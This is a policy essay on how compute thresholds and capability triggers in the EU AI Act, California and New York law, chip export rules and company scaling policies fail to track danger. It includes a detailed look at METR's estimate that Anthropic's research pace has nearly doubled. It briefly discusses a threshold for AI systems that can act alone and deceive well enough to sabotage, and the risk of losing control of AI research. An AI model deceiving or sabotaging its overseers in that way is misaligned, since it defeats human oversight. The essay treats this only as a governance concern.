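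The Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, including parameter count, training data, benchmark results and number of users. Another criterion is high impact on the market, which is presumed for a model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But the February note moved work on the systemic-risk criteria to the list of things to set aside. Until that work is finished, designations based on capability will depend heavily on the Commission's judgment in each case, and the compute threshold will determine most classifications.

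Whether the threshold should go up depends on which danger it is for. Suppose the EU wants to cover whatever is near the frontier, because a company is most likely to lose control of its research there. Compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a line drawn at the end of 2023 should have risen by the end of 2026 to:

10²⁵ × 5³ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Now suppose the EU wants to cover every model with the skills of a 2023 frontier model, because those skills would help a criminal. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute required threefold a year, the line should have fallen to:

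10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The two answers differ by a factor of about 3,400. The lower one is close to 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission's guidelines use as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, so a threshold there would cover nearly every general-purpose model. I don't expect a delegated act that changes one number to satisfy both sides, because they are trying to regulate different things.

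### Harmless models above the line and dangerous ones below it

Frontier models surpassed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B long ago, but its training compute is almost four times the EU's threshold. Every surpassed model above the threshold takes up some of the regulator's time and costs its developer money. Raising the threshold would avoid this.

Raising the threshold would also let more capable models through. The open-weight GLM series shows how this could happen. GLM-5, from early 2026, has about 40 billion active parameters and was trained on about 28.5 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts its training compute at 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion, or about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If its successor GLM 5.3, which broke into six versions of Firefox, used the same base with modest further training, it is below the EU's threshold and about 15 times below California's.

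The rules for modified models leave another gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The reasoning training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's training compute. A company could therefore make a similar improvement to an open-weight model without taking on those duties.

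### California, New York and the chip rules

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates also earned more than $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send California summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

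The compute half of this test may already exclude leading models. Anthropic says its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. California also counts later fine-tuning and the compute used for any earlier model the developer built on, so Anthropic may be counting differently. But if the figures are comparable, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 are not "frontier models" under the law, possibly including the top-ranked Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic would remain a covered company as long as it had trained one larger model.

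The revenue threshold deliberately excludes small developers. Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind GLM, had revenue of about $43 million in 2024, which would have had to grow more than elevenfold in a year to reach California's threshold. Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford to write safety reports, but it doesn't help much in identifying who can release a model that criminals will use.

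New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. The version the legislature passed in June also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That clause directly addressed one of the ways compute stops tracking capability, though it would have missed models distilled for less.

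Chip export rules use compute at an earlier stage, before anyone has trained a model. Since 2023 the main US measure has been *total processing performance*:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a rating of about 15,800. Exporters need a licence to sell chips rated at 4,800 or more to China. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese buyers with a rating of about 2,370. But the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. Like MTOPS in the 1990s, the rating left out memory speed, and this omission mattered more as companies moved compute from training to inference. In January 2026 the Commerce Department added memory speed to its criteria for which advanced chips it would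 consider for export to China case by case.

Congress is considering broader powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A trigger at release comes too late for harms that begin with internal use.
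- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Somebody would then have to measure that speed, which has proved difficult at Anthropic.

### From effective compute to described abilities

Company commitments began with a number too. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase. These triggers allowed for algorithmic progress, but nobody knew how fast that was. With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving by a factor *g*, the time between tests under Anthropic's rule is:

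months between tests = 12 × log 4 ÷ log (5*g*)

This gives about seven months if *g* is 2, the low end of Ho's range, and three months if *g* is 50, the high end. Anthropic also wanted a safety margin, so that a model that passed its tests would still be safe after a further sixfold increase. In 2024 it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques (Anthropic, 2026).

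The companies now describe the abilities that worry them. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is reached when a model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. This threshold is much closer to the harm than a FLOP count, but it is harder to check, as the trial of beginners in a virus lab showed.

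Another threshold in the same policy depends on deployment as well as skill. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and can act alone and deceive well enough to make sabotage plausible. Anthropic expects this to happen first inside AI companies. Permissions probably mattered most in the testing incidents of 2026, but none of the laws in the table has a numerical trigger for them.

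Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, compared with both the rate Anthropic would expect and its fastest rate over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use the pace of progress. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 treats self-improvement as "Critical" if, for several months, AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Google DeepMind's version of September 2025 has a level for AI that makes progress "substantially" faster than its historical rate, but gives no number. Anthropic would act at a twofold acceleration and OpenAI at a fivefold one. No evidence shows that people lose control at either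 rate.

The duties have also weakened in one respect. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that unilateral promise. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Crossing the research threshold should still lead it to log and analyse all critical AI development, strengthen its security and submit its risk report to outside review.

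### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Most of the team concluded that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

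The main evidence that the public can see is the slope of Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before:

| What METR measured | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| 95% range of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

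Anthropic's threshold is 2, and whether the company has crossed it depends on choices in the analysis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the 95% range reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how difficult the benchmarks are assumed to be, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Progress at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the increase.

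A one-off jump can also be mistaken for a lasting acceleration. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' normal progress in one year. If a new model brings half a year's progress at once and the slope then returns to normal, that year contains 1.5 years' progress, although nothing has permanently sped up. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by the old rate, but that unreleased models make this reading hard to defend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. On that reading, AI research has accelerated but its rate has not doubled.

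METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. A forecaster who followed only training compute would have missed the change.

Doubling the rate of progress also implies a much larger change in how people work. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate of progress, it would grow 81-fold (9²). If compute still grows only threefold, efficiency must grow 27-fold, which is three times its old rate on a logarithmic scale. Cotra assumes that efficiency speeds up two to three times, and squares this because experiments need compute as well as researchers' time, which gives a labour speed-up of four to nine times. Allowing for new ideas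 getting harder to find raises the rough estimate to ten.

Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about 12x, in informal polls on the messaging service Slack. Brinsa reports that METR considered this very loose evidence. People can feel far more productive at tasks that were not delaying the next model, so I would not put much weight on the similarity between the two figures.

Anthropic's redactions prevent the public from checking the strongest evidence, and Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but argued that the details could help other companies go faster. He may well be right, in which case publishing them could increase the danger the policy addresses.

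An earlier episode shows what outside review can add. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below 2, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used the private data to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

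METR also reviewed Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". Benzinga (2026) reports that by August Anthropic's task-based evaluations, which are more concrete than the survey, had begun to saturate. A trigger that depends on saturated tests is likely to fire late.

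### Amodei's proposed wait

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that EU law already contained much of what Amodei wanted. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further, proposing outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one.

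A jump in capability between two models triggers the duty here, and the duty applies to internal use. This suits the danger of losing control of AI research better than a trigger at public release. The main benefit of the wait would be time to examine the new model. The wait would slow research less than its length suggests, because the company can keep using its older models. Suppose the older models make research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it 2.5 times as fast (invented figures). Over 75 days, the company would lose 75 × 0.5, or about 38, days' worth of unassisted research, which the new model could make up in 15 days.

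"Much stronger" still needs a definition. If the law set it at five points on a capability index, a company could release a series of internal models three points apart and never have to wait. Measuring each model against the last one that went through a wait would prevent this. The scores would still be uncertain, since the 90% range for Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index was about seven points wide, which is more than the five-point threshold in this example.

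### Five ways to repair a trigger

*Scheduled updates* are the simplest fix. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to change the law's definitions. But a schedule doesn't determine whether a threshold should rise or fall. Officials updated the MTOPS limit often, and it rose with the computer market. A better law would require evidence about what models at the current threshold can do before anyone changes it.

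*Relative thresholds* rise with the largest known training run. A rule could, for example, cover every model within a factor of ten of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a number a regulator could handle. But one huge training run would exempt many other models without making any of them safer. A 10²⁸ FLOP run would raise the threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP, above Grok 4's training compute. Relative thresholds therefore suit dangers at the frontier, but not those from a fixed capability that takes less compute to reach each year.

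*Several variables at once* can reduce either kind of error, depending on how the law combines them. Suppose two variables each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly include 20% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent (all invented):

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models included |
|---|---|---|
| One variable alone | 20% | 20% |
| Either variable is enough | 4% | 36% |
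| Both variables are required | 36% | 4% |

California requires both compute and revenue for its heavier duties, which spares small companies but misses more models that should be covered. The EU starts with compute but can add models on other grounds, which is closer to the middle row. The errors of different variables are rarely independent, so the gain from combining them would usually be smaller. For example, compute and parameter count would both miss a small distilled model.

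*Rules aimed at companies* avoid the problem of counting compute for a single model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes triggers such as a developer's yearly spending on AI research. A company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute would be covered whether the money went to one large model, many experiments or synthetic data. The duties could also cover unreleased models and internal security. This approach is probably the best of the five for loss of control, since only a few companies are near that danger. It does little about a cheap open-weight model from a company with modest spending.

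*Direct testing* comes closest to the harm. But it takes skilled people, and the tests become less useful over time, as the UK AI Security Institute found with its hardest network, Zero Energy. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### Compute as a first filter

That staffing limit is the best argument for keeping compute. If each of the 36 people in the EU unit works 45 weeks a year, the unit has about 1,600 person-weeks. Assuming the staff do nothing else, they could spend 16 person-weeks on each of 100 models, or over 100 on each of 15. METR needed about 27 person-weeks to study a single question at one company.

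A regulator has to choose those 15 models before testing them, and a model's compute is known early enough for that. The short list only has to include most of the models that need a closer look, so compute doesn't have to measure danger accurately.

The filter also needs a way to identify capable models below the training-compute threshold, and short automated tests could provide one. At the prices the UK institute paid in July, running 100 hacking tasks on an open-weight model would cost at most about $600, not counting staff time. An official could run these tests on every popular open-weight release and send any model with an unusually high score for full testing, whatever its training compute.
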